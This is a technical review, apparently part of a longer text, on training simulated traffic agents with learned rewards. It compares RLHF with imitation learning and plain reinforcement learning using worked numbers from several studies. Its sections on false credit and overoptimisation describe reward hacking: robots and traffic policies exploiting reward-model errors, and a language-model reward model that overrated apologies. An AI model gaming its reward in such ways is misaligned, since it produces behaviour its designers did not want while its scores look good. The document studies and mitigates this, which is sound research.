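When a program does the labelling, experts still choose the features, weights and rules, and a mistake there can affect millions of labels instead of one. They can also check a small sample of the program's labels. At the speed of Tian and Goel's participants, one person could judge 500 pairs of scenes with ten road users in about 41 minutes. If she often disagreed with the program, the researchers could look for the feature or rule responsible before training on the rest.

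## How a learned reward fails and what limits the damage

A reward model can go wrong because of what the raters saw, which clips they labelled, what the model learned from their answers, or how the agents changed once they trained on it. An early mistake usually carries through to the later stages, and training can turn a small scoring error into common behaviour in the simulated traffic. Some of these failures have occurred in traffic studies, while the best evidence for others comes from robots and language models.

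### Missing information and false credit

Raters make mistakes, and they sometimes react to things the reward model has no information about. In Tien and colleagues' simulated robot tasks, both problems could make the learned reward worse.

The lane-change study has a gap of the second kind. The raters watched video clips, but Wang and colleagues' reward model, like the car itself, had no direct information about vehicles approaching from behind. If a rater rejects a lane change because it makes a car behind brake, the model can only link the rejection to something else, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. This probably did little harm on the study's fast road, where all the other vehicles were slower than the trained car. In a motorway merge, however, the driver coming up from behind often matters most.

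The labels may also leave out dangerous driving. Wang and colleagues' raters skipped possible collisions, though the effect of these omissions on crashes is unknown.

Even with plenty of labels, the model can give credit to a feature that merely accompanies good driving, as hard braking did in the merge example. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this *reward confusion*. Tien and colleagues' results show how badly it can mislead. They scored two policies for each task, one trained on the learned reward and one trained on the true reward:

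| Task | Policy trained on the learned reward: learned score | Same policy: true score | Policy trained on the true reward: learned score | Same policy: true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 45 | −43 | 3 | −6 |
| Feeding a person | 277 | −27 | 124 | 129 |
| Scratching an itch | 17 | −47 | 10 | 248 |

The learned reward scored the worse policy higher every time, so the training algorithm was not the cause of the failure. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The reward model correctly scored a folded arm below a successful reach, but it gave a very high score to a folded arm that was spinning. Predicting held-out preferences more accurately did not reliably improve the policy, and in some cases higher accuracy coincided with a worse one.

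Something similar happened in traffic, though without human raters, when Tian and Goel's network mistook smoothness for realism.

### Overoptimisation

People usually label clips from the reference model, but training then changes how the agents drive. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a shift in data, because researchers fit the reward model to one policy's output and use it to score another's. According to its analysis, standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited training data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that the reward model has to be reliable on the behaviour that training will produce, so good accuracy on existing labels is not enough.

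The typical sign of *overoptimisation* is a reward that keeps rising while the real goal suffers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied it in language models by training on one reward model and checking the results with a stronger one. The stronger model's score can eventually fall, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that the gap between the two scores grows predictably with the strength of the training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, which a language model can easily add to any answer.

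Some of the gap would appear even if the reward model's errors were random. Suppose the true quality of merges follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds an unrelated error with the same spread. The highest-scoring merge out of ten scores 2.2 on average, and the highest-scoring out of 1,000 scores 4.6. In both cases, on average, half the score is error. True quality still improves, but only half as fast as the score. The gap is wider if the largest errors favour bad driving, such as never leaving the slip road.

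TrafficRLHF provides a limited check for overoptimisation. Cao and colleagues retrained different parts of CTG and measured the results under no-collision guidance. Lower is better in every column:

| Part of CTG retrained | Reward cost | Failure rate | Realism deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.21 | 0.271 | 0.569 |
| Encoder | 9.1 | 0.176 | 0.432 |
| Decoder | 5.2 | 0.102 | 0.391 |
| Whole model | 3.7 | 0.054 | 0.376 |

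The versions with a lower reward cost also had fewer failures and more realistic acceleration, so they show no sign of overoptimisation. But the benefit to realism shrank, with realism deviation falling by 0.033 for each point that reward cost fell between the first two rows and by only about 0.010 between the later rows. Realism got worse when the agents had to reach a waypoint, but the paper gives no reward cost for that test, so it is unclear whether the learned score was still improving.

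The clearest examples of overoptimisation in traffic involve automatic labels. Tian and Goel's agents became less realistic when trained on too few comparisons, and CRAFT's agents crashed more often when its evaluator had too much influence.

### Agents that adapt to each other

If all the agents train on the same reward model, they learn to drive among cars with the same faults. Suppose the model overvalues large gaps. Cars on the motorway then leave plenty of room, so merging cars never have to use a tight gap, and the traffic may look reasonable. The self-driving car under test has not trained on this reward and follows a lorry at a normal distance. A simulated car trying to merge between them has never practised with a gap that small, so it stops at the end of the slip road.

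For learned rewards, this is an inference. The closest demonstration is Pan and colleagues' motorway test, which used a hand-written reward. Some cars blocked the slip road so that the others could go faster. Wang and colleagues leave interactions between several trained agents to future work. A simple test would replace half of the fine-tuned agents with copies of the reference model. If the rest then drive much worse, they have probably come to depend on each other's habits.

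### The penalty for leaving the reference model

The usual protection against overoptimisation is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from the reference model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the result as

penalised reward = r − β log(π / π_ref)

As before, π and π_ref are a rollout's probabilities under the new policy and the reference model, and a larger β means a stronger penalty. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), the penalty keeps the policy close to the examples on which the reward model is well trained. It also stops the policy from producing only the highest-scoring outputs, which would be useless for simulating varied traffic.

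The best policy under this penalty gives each rollout a probability proportional to π_ref × e^(r/β), the same result that direct preference optimisation relies on. Suppose 5 percent of the reference model's merges contain a faulty manoeuvre, such as stopping on the slip road for no reason. The reward model mistakenly gives this manoeuvre a reward of 2 and everything else 0. With β = 1, the faulty manoeuvre has a weight of 0.05 × e² = 0.37, compared with 0.95 for everything else, so its share rises to

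0.37 / (0.37 + 0.95) = 28 percent

The last column of this table shows what would happen if the reward model correctly gave the manoeuvre −2 instead:

| β | Share of faulty merges if the reward is mistaken (+2) | Share of faulty merges if the reward is correct (−2) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 8% | 3% |
| 1 | 28% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 74% | 0.1% |

A strong penalty limits the damage from a mistaken reward, but it also preserves the reference model's faults. With β = 4, a mistaken reward raises the share of faulty merges only to 8 percent, but a correct reward leaves about three-fifths of the faulty merges in place. To choose the ideal β, researchers would need to know which of the reward model's scores are wrong, and if they knew that, they could correct the scores instead. *PIRA* (2025) notes that methods that keep a policy close to its starting data often fail to use its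 full potential.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a mistaken reward of 4 with β = 1 would also produce 74 percent faulty merges. The scale of a reward model partly reflects how consistently the raters answered, so researchers can't simply copy β from another study.

A large enough reward error can overcome the penalty even for a very rare manoeuvre. If the manoeuvre occurs in one merge in 10,000 and mistakenly receives a reward of 10, the best policy with β = 1 performs it in 69 percent of merges.

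In traffic simulation, Ahmadi and colleagues used a penalty of this kind to keep training stable when they fine-tuned a model on Waymo's realism score. Wang and colleagues instead froze most of their network. This limits which parts of the network training can change, but it doesn't directly limit how differently the car drives, since the unfrozen layers alone can turn a cautious choice into a reckless one.

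### Limiting the situations that agents reach

Small changes in an agent's actions at each step can add up to very different traffic. Suppose each car driven by the reference model has a 0.2 probability of leaving the slip road at each of 20 steps. About 1 percent of the cars are still on it at the end. If training lowers the probability to 0.1, about 12 percent are still on it.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) therefore penalise changes in the states a policy visits as well as in its actions. They define a *proxy* as a reward that correlates with the true goal over the states and actions visited by some base policy. *Reward hacking* occurs when training on the proxy produces a policy that does worse on the true goal than the base policy did. The definition covers both written and learned rewards, but excludes rewards that were never related to the goal and policies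 that are merely less good than they could be.

Average speed on the motorway fits this definition. When the base policy follows a common model of human driving, higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys. This correlation no longer holds when cars block the slip road, which human drivers rarely do. Pan and colleagues found the opposite correlation in the same task, so the result probably depends on whose driving one measures.

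Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much the policy improves:

true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − c²) × D)) / c

Each improvement is measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy, c is the correlation between the two rewards, and D measures how much the visited states and actions have changed. Suppose c is 0.8 and the proxy improves by 1.5. If D is 4, the true improvement is at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8 = 0.38. If D is 9, the lower bound is −0.38, so the true reward may have fallen.

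D is the *chi-squared divergence*, which increases more than KL divergence when a rare situation becomes common. Suppose cars spend 1 percent of their time stopped on the slip road before training and 20 percent afterwards. The chi-squared divergence is then 3.6 and the KL divergence is 0.43. If the cars had spent only 0.1 percent of their time there before training, the chi-squared divergence would be 40, but the KL divergence would only about double, to 0.88.

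Calculating D exactly is impractical because it depends on everything the cars do over a whole drive. Laidlaw and colleagues instead train a second network to tell the new policy's driving from the base policy's, and subtract more reward where the driving looks unfamiliar. They tested this on the motorway merge, where the true reward is minus the total journey time:

| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
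|---|---|
| Trained on average speed, no penalty | −57.4 |
| Base policy | −2.28 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states | −2.18 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions together | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

The usual penalty on actions prevented the disaster and achieved 70 percent of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. Penalising states and actions together achieved 84 percent. Penalising states alone was barely better than keeping the base policy, and a KL version of that penalty gave very different results between runs. The traffic result therefore supports constraining both states and actions rather than states alone. The case for including states is stronger in the paper's insulin-dosing test, where penalties on actions did no better than the base policy.

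The table shows each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers found using the true reward. With human raters there is no true reward, so the best strength would be harder to find. The method also needs a reasonably good base policy. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, the reference policies were too weak for any penalty of this kind to work well, and repairing the reward gave better results.

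### Fresh labels on new rollouts

Researchers can ask people to judge the agents' new driving instead of keeping the agents close to driving that people have already judged. They collect comparisons of the latest rollouts, refit the reward model, train the policy again and repeat.

Wolf and colleagues tested four such rounds, each with 1,000 instructions, on a small language model. They used a much larger reward model instead of people to label the comparisons. Overoptimisation decreased as the learned reward model improved, but for most versions of the method the gains shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after four. Keeping all the old comparisons worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was also safer, because policies that continued from a later version often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

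For traffic, the main obstacle is labelling time. At the speed of Tian and Goel's participants, 1,000 comparisons would take about 80 minutes for scenes with ten road users and more than eight hours for scenes with 40. Four rounds of the larger scenes would take about 33 hours, which is manageable for a company but a lot for a small research group. Some recent methods for language models try to keep the reward model accurate as the policy changes without asking people for new judgements. But if cars start stopping on the slip road only after training, the old comparisons will include no judgements of that behaviour.

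More labels don't guarantee steady progress. In the reward-repair experiments, the competing methods often improved and then got worse again as comparisons accumulated, because a small change in the reward could cause a large change in the policy. The last round may therefore not be the best. Even the repaired reward led to worse results in the insulin test when training continued for long enough.

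Engineers can also create unfamiliar driving before training, as Kazantzidis and colleagues did with their deliberately unsafe drives. Raters then don't have to stay for repeated rounds, but the method covers only faults that the engineers can imagine. In a traffic simulation, an engineer could steer one car into a near-miss or leave it on the slip road, then ask raters to compare the result with an ordinary merge.

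### Several reward models

Researchers can also train several reward models, as Christiano and colleagues did, and treat disagreement between them as a warning. The three models in this example agree about an ordinary merge but disagree about a car that stays on the slip road:

| Behaviour | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary merge | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
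| Staying on the slip road | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

If the reward is the average of the models' scores, one mistakenly high score is enough to make staying on the slip road the better choice. Using the lowest score avoids this but makes the agents more conservative, because the models' scores may also differ for rare human driving that raters seldom saw.

The evidence for this remedy is modest. PIRA describes the protection as partial, and Wolf and colleagues included the lowest-score version because averaging had brought only limited gains in earlier work. Models fitted to the same answers can also make the same mistake, such as always scoring a larger gap higher, and then their agreement is misleading.

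### Fixed safety rules

A fixed rule works however the reward model scores a manoeuvre. In the example with 5 percent faulty merges, a rule that blocked them would reduce their share to zero for any β. But somebody has to identify the fault first, and Laidlaw and colleagues point out that constraints move the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints.

Rules also cover only the situations their designers anticipated. The car-following rule in the lane-change study, for example, did not protect cars in the next lane. As with safety shields, rules for traffic agents should mainly block what no real car could do, such as driving through a barrier without slowing down.

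### Blind judgement of the finished agents

None of these measures can confirm that people prefer the resulting traffic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing the final system with new human judgements as well as safety tests. For traffic, those judgements could come from a blind before-and-after comparison, which TrafficRLHF lacked. The comparison should use people and scenes that did not contribute to the reward model's training data.

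Such a test needs far less labelling than training does. If people chose the fine-tuned traffic in 60 percent of 200 independent comparisons, the standard error would be about 3.5 percentage points, so a true 50–50 split would be unlikely. At 4.9 seconds per comparison, 200 pairs of scenes with ten road users would take about 16 minutes. Leaving out such a short test is hard to justify after collecting hundreds of labels and training several models.

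Researchers could also repeat the test on versions of the agents saved at five points during training, which would take about 80 minutes. If the learned reward kept rising after people stopped preferring the newer traffic, that would be direct evidence of overoptimisation, and researchers could go back to the version people liked best.

Raters making pairwise judgements can still miss a loss of variety, since they may well prefer traffic in which nobody merges carelessly. Researchers therefore also need to count how often each kind of merge occurs over thousands of rollouts and compare the frequencies with those in driving logs.

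## Comparison with imitation learning and plain reinforcement learning

Driving logs contain ordinary and careless merges in roughly the proportions that occur on the recorded roads. Imitation learning can copy that mix without anyone judging a rollout, and adding a collision penalty to reinforcement learning takes only a few lines of code. Human feedback is therefore worth the effort only if it adds something to these two simpler methods, both of which have improved since TrafficRLHF appeared in 2023.

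### How small errors compound

Imitation learning is good at reproducing behaviour that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as how hard drivers brake in dense traffic or how long they wait before changing lane. A model that gives a probability to each possible movement can also represent drivers who react differently to the same situation. The main weakness of imitation learning is that errors compound in closed loop.

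Suppose a merging car makes a bad choice in 1 percent of familiar situations, and every choice after the first bad one is also bad. On average, it makes 1.3 bad choices over 16 decisions and 25 over 80, so five times as many decisions lead to about 20 times as many bad ones. Without compounding, the averages would be 0.16 and 0.8. This is a worst case, because real policies often recover, but it helps explain why Montali and colleagues' prediction model became so much less realistic when it replanned more often.

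Zhang, Tu and colleagues, whose motorway agents learned to slow down to avoid penalties, also measured this effect. They trained one policy by *behaviour cloning*, the open-loop form of imitation, in which the policy is trained only on recorded situations. When it drove in closed loop, 22 percent of its cars collided and 59 percent left the road. Yet after five seconds its cars were on average only 4.5 metres from the real drivers, closer than with any other method in the study. Most of that distance was along the road, where it does little harm. The average sideways error was 1.8 metres, about half a lane, which is enough to put a car partly into the next lane or off the road.

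A second policy was trained by closed-loop imitation, which means it drove through whole scenes during training and learned to reduce its distance from the log at every step. Only 0.9 percent of its cars collided and 2.5 percent left the road. On ordinary motorway traffic, closed-loop imitation therefore eliminated most of these failures without a reward function or human raters.

### CAT-K: practising near the log

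Closed-loop imitation has a problem when a driver could reasonably have done something else. Suppose the real driver merged ahead of the test car, but the policy merges behind it during training. The simulated car is then behind its logged position, and the quickest way back is through the test car.

Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, avoid this with a method called CAT-K, short for "closest among top-K". Their model chooses each agent's next half-second movement from a list of 2,048. After ordinary imitation training, the model drives through the recorded scenes again. At each step, the program takes the K movements that the model considers most probable and carries out the one that ends nearest the logged position. In this example, the real driver sped up:

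| Movement | Model's probability | Distance from the log afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.50 | 3 m |
| Hold speed | 0.30 | 1.5 m |
| Speed up gently | 0.15 | 0.5 m |
| Speed up as the driver did | 0.05 | 0 m |

With K = 3, the car speeds up gently and ends up half a metre behind the logged position. The program then finds the movement on the full list that would bring the car closest to the next logged position, and training makes that movement more likely. The model learns to correct the kind of error it actually makes, and the car stays close enough to the log for the correction to make sense.

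With K = 1, the car would follow the model's first choice and brake. With K = 4, it would copy the log and never practise recovering. The researchers compared several ways of continuing to train the same model, using 880 test scenes:

| Further training | Realism score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7581 |
| More open-loop imitation | 0.7590 |
| Driving with the most probable movement (K = 1) | 0.6361 |
| Driving with a random choice from the top five | 0.6478 |
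| CAT-K, K = 5 | 0.7423 |
| CAT-K, K = 32 | 0.7616 |
| CAT-K, K = 64 | 0.7602 |

Letting the model drive freely and then training it to return to the logged trajectory made it much worse. Even CAT-K made the model worse when K was 5, presumably because none of the five most probable movements was close enough to what the driver did.

On Waymo's 2024 leaderboard, a model with 7 million parameters scored 0.7702 after closed-loop training with CAT-K, compared with 0.7591 for the original version and 0.7614 for a similar model with 102 million parameters. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues also got the small model to 0.7671 with ordinary imitation learning by tuning it thoroughly, so only about 0.003 of the 0.011 gain is clearly due to CAT-K.

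They also tried the method on a self-driving car's planner and reported 25.7 percent fewer collisions and 33.9 percent less off-road driving. Across the 880 test scenes, the number with collisions fell from about 50 to 37. The car left the road in about three scenes instead of five, which is too few to conclude much about off-road driving.

CAT-K still has no standard except the log. It contains no collision penalty, and it copies unexplained stops, as the CRAFT researchers found.

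### Adding a penalty for crashes

Ordinary driving logs contain few emergencies, so imitation gives a policy little practice with them. Zhang, Tu and colleagues tested their policies on invented motorway scenarios in which one scripted car does something difficult to respond to, such as cutting in suddenly or braking hard. The closed-loop imitation policy had done well on ordinary traffic, but 12 percent of the cars it controlled crashed in these scenarios.

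Their solution, Reinforcing Traffic Rules (RTR), combines imitation and reinforcement learning:

loss = distance from the log + λ × infractions

An infraction is a collision or leaving the road, and λ sets how much it counts. The researchers wanted the most human-like policy that commits no infractions, but they used a fixed λ, which allows a few infractions if avoiding them would take the policy too far from the log. The exact value mattered little, as between 0.38 and 0.52 percent of cars collided in ordinary traffic with λ at 1, 5 or 10.

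Half of the training scenes come from logs and half are invented. Both parts of the loss apply in logged scenes, but only the infraction penalty applies in invented ones, because they have no human driver to copy. The cars move according to simple equations, so the training program can calculate how a small change in steering now would affect a car's position several seconds later, and adjust the policy accordingly.

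The researchers used the same network design for every method:

| Method | Collisions, ordinary traffic | Off-road, ordinary traffic | Distance from the log after 5 s | Collisions, invented scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 22.1% | 58.7% | 4.5 m | 17.0% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 0.9% | 2.5% | 5.0 m | 12.1% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.2% | 0.2% | 56.9 m | 4.3% |
| The same with a bonus for driving at the speed limit | 1.5% | 1.0% | 21.3 m | 7.0% |
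| Behaviour cloning plus reinforcement learning | 3.1% | 1.9% | 47.3 m | 4.5% |
| RTR | 0.4% | 0.2% | 5.2 m | 3.6% |

Plain reinforcement learning had the fewest collisions in ordinary traffic, but its cars were 57 metres from the real drivers after five seconds, almost entirely along the road. A car starting at the same speed would have to brake at about 4.6 metres per second squared for the whole five seconds to fall that far behind, which is hard braking for no reason on a motorway. The speed bonus more than halved the distance but raised collisions from 0.2 to 1.5 percent, a typical trade-off when designers add a term to a hand-written reward.

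Combining imitation with an infraction penalty doesn't always work. Behaviour cloning teaches the policy what to do only in recorded situations. Once a car drifts away from them, only the infraction penalty applies, and the car slows down much as it does under plain reinforcement learning. RTR avoids this because its imitation loss also applies to situations that the policy's own actions lead to.

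Most of RTR's improvement in emergencies comes from training on invented scenarios. When the researchers trained it on logs alone, 9.6 percent of cars collided in emergencies, compared with 3.6 percent when they added invented scenarios. RTR also did better than closed-loop imitation on 84 scenarios of kinds it had never practised, with 5.0 percent of cars colliding compared with 11.8 percent. Its lead over plain reinforcement learning in the table, 3.6 against 4.3 percent, is well within the margin of error.

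Another test also suggests that RTR's traffic is realistic. The researchers used each method to generate 589 scenes, trained a separate model on those scenes to predict traffic, and tested its predictions on real recordings. The final error was 1.6 metres with RTR's traffic, 1.8 with closed-loop imitation and 15.4 with plain reinforcement learning. The test is a useful check because the prediction model was trained without the infraction penalty or the imitation loss. However, all the real traffic in the study came from motorways, and the researchers did not ask people to judge the driving.

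### Self-play with a human-driving model as a guide

RTR needs a log for every scene in which it learns human habits. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, replace the log with a model that has already learned from one. Their agents learn by self-play, driving among copies of themselves. At each step, a frozen imitation model trained with CAT-K gives a probability to the movement the agent chose:

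reward = task reward + α log π_ref

The task reward is −0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road, with an optional bonus for reaching a destination. The other term is higher for movements that are more human-like according to the reference model. A movement with a probability of 0.5 under that model has a log probability of −0.7, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a log probability of −6.9. With α = 0.1, the less likely movement would therefore lower the reward by 0.69, nearly as much as a collision.

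This term doesn't fully preserve the variety of human driving. Suppose the reference model speeds up in 70 percent of merges and slows down in 30 percent. An agent would get the highest average reward by always speeding up. SPACeR therefore also subtracts β times the KL divergence between the agent's probabilities and the reference model's. For a single decision with no task reward at stake, the best probabilities are proportional to

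π_ref^((α + β)/β)

If α and β are equal, this squares the reference probabilities before rescaling them. The share of cars that slow down falls from 30 to 16 percent, and a careless manoeuvre that the reference model performs once in 100 merges happens once in 10,000. A smaller α or a larger β would preserve more variety.

Chang and colleagues also found that, with the reference model guiding the agents, they could drop the hand-written reward for reaching a destination without hurting performance. In earlier self-play systems, agents earned this reward on arrival and then disappeared, which taught them to accelerate unnaturally.

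Training used 10,000 Waymo scenes and ran for a billion steps. In the main test, the policy controlled only the cars, while pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded trajectories.

| Method | Realism score | Distance from the log, closest rollout | Scenes simulated per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without a reference model | 0.710 | 12.7 m | 212 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 | 4.1 m | 212 |
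| CAT-K | 0.766 | 1.5 m | 22.5 |

The reference model closed a little over half of the realism gap between self-play and CAT-K. SPACeR's agents also collided and left the road less often than those of the imitation models. Their network has about 65,000 parameters, which makes the simulation more than nine times as fast. For a company that runs millions of tests, that speed may be worth some loss of realism.

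Zhang, Tu and colleagues had tried something similar and got poor results. When they replaced RTR's logs with a frozen imitation policy, the cars ended up 15 or 26 metres from the real drivers, depending on how they applied the guidance, compared with 5 metres for RTR. SPACeR's reference model was trained on a larger and more varied dataset, but SPACeR's agents are further from the logs than the reference model is. Logs seem to be a better guide than a learned model where they exist.

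Like a reward model fitted to human judgements, a reference model can score situations that nobody recorded. But if self-play produces traffic unlike anything in the logs, the reference model may wrongly predict what a human would do, and the reward model has the same weakness.

### One imitation model, five rewards

Rewards are hard to compare across these studies because the networks, data and tests differ. Ahmadi and colleagues provide the closest like-for-like test in RLFTSim. They fine-tuned one imitation-trained model with five different rewards and tested every version on the same 44,097 Waymo scenes.

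Two of the five rewards use Waymo's realism score, which is awkward to train on because it gives one number for a whole group of rollouts. If the group scores 0.78, the number doesn't show which rollouts helped. Scoring each rollout alone is possible but misses what it adds to the group. The researchers' solution is to leave out each rollout in turn and see how the score changes:

reward for rollout i = average of all the leave-one-out scores − score without rollout i

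For example, suppose a logged car drove slowly half of the time and fast the other half. In three of four rollouts the simulated car is always slow, and in the fourth it is always fast. Counting speed alone and ignoring the small number that Waymo adds to each bin, the scores are:

| Rollout | Score on its own | Group's score without it | Leave-one-out reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three slow ones | 0 | 0.47 | −0.12 |
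| The fast one | 0 | 0 | +0.35 |

All four rollouts get zero when scored separately, because each misses half of the logged speeds. The leave-one-out reward credits the fast rollout, because without it the group would contain no fast driving. This reward therefore preserves variety better than one that scores each rollout separately. A weakness of the score itself is that two slow rollouts and two fast ones would get the best possible speed score, even though the real driver drove at both speeds and none of the simulated ones did.

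Ahmadi and colleagues show that the variance of this reward falls with the square of the number of rollouts, and present this as a reason for its stability. Part of the fall occurs simply because one rollout affects the score of a large group less than that of a small one, which makes the rewards themselves smaller.

These are the results after fine-tuning:

| Reward | Realism score | Distance from the log, closest rollout |
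|---|---|---|
| None (the imitation model) | 0.7804 | 1.302 m |
| Collisions and off-road driving | 0.7786 | 1.346 m |
| Path error | 0.7801 | 1.320 m |
| Collisions, off-road driving and path error | 0.7803 | 1.331 m |
| Realism score, each rollout alone | 0.7821 | 1.323 m |
| Realism score, leave-one-out | 0.7830 | 1.315 m |

The best reward raised the score by only 0.0026, and the standard error of each score is about 0.0003. In a scene-by-scene comparison, the leave-one-out reward was significantly better than every alternative. But that test accounts for variation between scenes, not between training runs, so repeating the training could change the order of methods this close.

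It is also unsurprising that a model trained on the realism score does best on it. The paper acknowledges that the score is only a proxy for realism, and nobody judged whether the fine-tuned traffic looked more like human driving.

Other measurements are more informative because the winning reward didn't target them directly. On a fifth of the test scenes, the collision and off-road reward lowered the collision rate from 5.67 to 4.51 percent, and the leave-one-out reward lowered it to 4.53 percent. A reward based on realism therefore reduced collisions about as much as a direct penalty on them. The penalty reduced off-road driving more, from 15.1 to 14.0 percent, compared with 14.7 percent for the leave-one-out reward.

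The reward that combined path error with the safety penalties seems to have had the unwanted effect of making the rollouts more alike. On the same fifth of the scenes, the average rollout of the model trained with it was 2.39 metres from the log, compared with 2.59 for the original model, but its closest rollout was slightly further away, at 1.32 metres compared with 1.30. This is probably because the path-error term pulls all the rollouts towards the same recorded path.

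The study's comparison between reinforcement learning and CAT-K is also fair, because the researchers retrained CAT-K from the same starting model. On the smaller set of scenes, the best scores were 0.7818 for reinforcement learning with the leave-one-out reward and 0.7810 for CAT-K. The starting model scored 0.7769 and a copy of the logs scores 0.8293, so each method closed less than a tenth of the gap between them. Reinforcement learning was slightly better at interactions with other road users, and CAT-K at keeping to the road. An engineer could reasonably choose whichever is easier to run.

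Fine-tuning helped more when the imitation model was weaker. After one pass through the training data, the model scored 0.7507, and fine-tuning with the leave-one-out reward raised this to 0.7642. The gain was large partly because the model still had basic errors to correct, and more imitation training would also have corrected many of them. With 32 passes, imitation alone reached 0.7769.

### Human preferences on top of imitation

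None of the methods described so far uses people's judgements. *VL-DPO* compares imitation with training on human preferences, but for a self-driving car's planner, which predicts the car's path over the next five seconds. The study used 2,037 training scenes and 479 test scenes, each with three possible paths that people had scored from 0 to 10.

They first fine-tuned the planner to imitate the highest-scoring path in each scene. They then trained it further with direct preference optimisation, using either pairs of the human-scored paths or pairs made by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that can interpret images. They gave Gemini camera images and overhead drawings of 12 paths the planner proposed, and had it answer questions about the scene and pick the best path. Pairing its choice with each of the others gave 11 comparisons per scene.

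| Training | Rater score | Distance from the top-rated path |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| Gemini's pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation of the top-rated path | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation, then human pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation, then Gemini's pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

The rater score is calculated by matching the planner's path to paths that people scored. Imitating the path people scored highest raised the rater score by 0.55 points, and adding Gemini's comparisons of the planner's own paths raised it by another 0.32. Without imitation, the comparisons raised the score much less and moved the planner further from that path. Imitating one good path was therefore more useful than learning from the comparisons.

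The paper suggests, plausibly, that training on Gemini's pairs worked better than training on human pairs because Gemini's show more ways of driving badly. But the comparison is uneven, because each scene had up to 11 pairs from Gemini and only three from people, and the human pairs didn't come from the planner's own proposals. Gemini probably didn't do better by choosing better paths, since the ones it picked scored only 7.30, compared with 7.23 for those the planner considered most likely. Training on the human pairs also brought the planner closest to the top-rated path, and Gemini's lead of 0.15 points isn't decisive, given 479 test scenes and no margins of error.

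These results may not carry over to simulated traffic. The planner only had to predict a path, so its errors could not compound. Gemini also relied on images from the self-driving car's cameras, and the recordings include no such images for the other road users. For traffic agents, a model of this kind would have to judge from an overhead view or from artificial images.

### Choosing and combining the methods

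| | Imitation learning | Plain reinforcement learning | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Driving logs, ideally hundreds of thousands of scenes | A simulator and starting situations, which engineers can invent | Rollouts with human judgements, and usually a policy that already drives |
| What training optimises | The probability of the recorded movements, or closeness to them | A hand-written reward | A reward model fitted to people's choices |
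| Typical failure | Errors compound, and rare emergencies go badly | Safe but unnatural driving, or a loophole in the reward | The policy exploits errors in the reward model, or rare behaviour disappears |
| Human labour | Little beyond collecting and cleaning logs | Designing and checking the reward | Hundreds or thousands of comparisons, with more if the driving changes |
| Best use | Ordinary traffic in all its variety | Emergencies and faults that a program can detect | Faults that people can see but can't write as a formula |

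Researchers seldom use one method alone. They usually start with imitation because trial and error is much easier for a policy that can already drive. Imitation also remains useful afterwards, as an extra loss in RTR and TrafficRLHF or as a reference model in SPACeR and RLFTSim. Without that extra loss or reference model, a policy can lose any human habit that the reward doesn't measure.

A collision penalty is most valuable in situations where logs are scarce, because the policy can learn little from imitation there. On ordinary Waymo scenes, adding a penalty made a strong imitation model safer but slightly less realistic. On invented motorway emergencies, training with a penalty cut collisions by more than two-thirds compared with imitation alone.

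Human judgements make most sense after imitation learning and plain reinforcement learning. In the merging scene, an agent can learn from logs which gaps drivers accept, and a penalty can stop it from hitting the lorry. Raters might still notice that the agent drifts towards the test car, straightens up and drifts again before merging. If that movement is rare in the rollouts and causes no collision, it may have little effect on training with the other two methods. Asking people about such cases would also require far fewer labels than using their judgements to teach the agent to stay on the road.

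However, this division of labour is untested. None of the studies compared here trains traffic agents on human judgements and then tests them against current imitation and reinforcement learning methods on the same benchmark. TrafficRLHF compared its fine-tuned models mainly with the same models before fine-tuning. Ahmadi and colleagues mention TrafficRLHF as related work but don't use it as a baseline.

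A fair trial would start from one imitation-trained model and give four copies the same amount of further training, each with a different method: CAT-K, a collision penalty, Waymo's realism score or a reward model fitted to human comparisons. New raters would then compare the rollouts blind. They are needed because Waymo's score and the learned reward would each be biased towards the copy trained on it.
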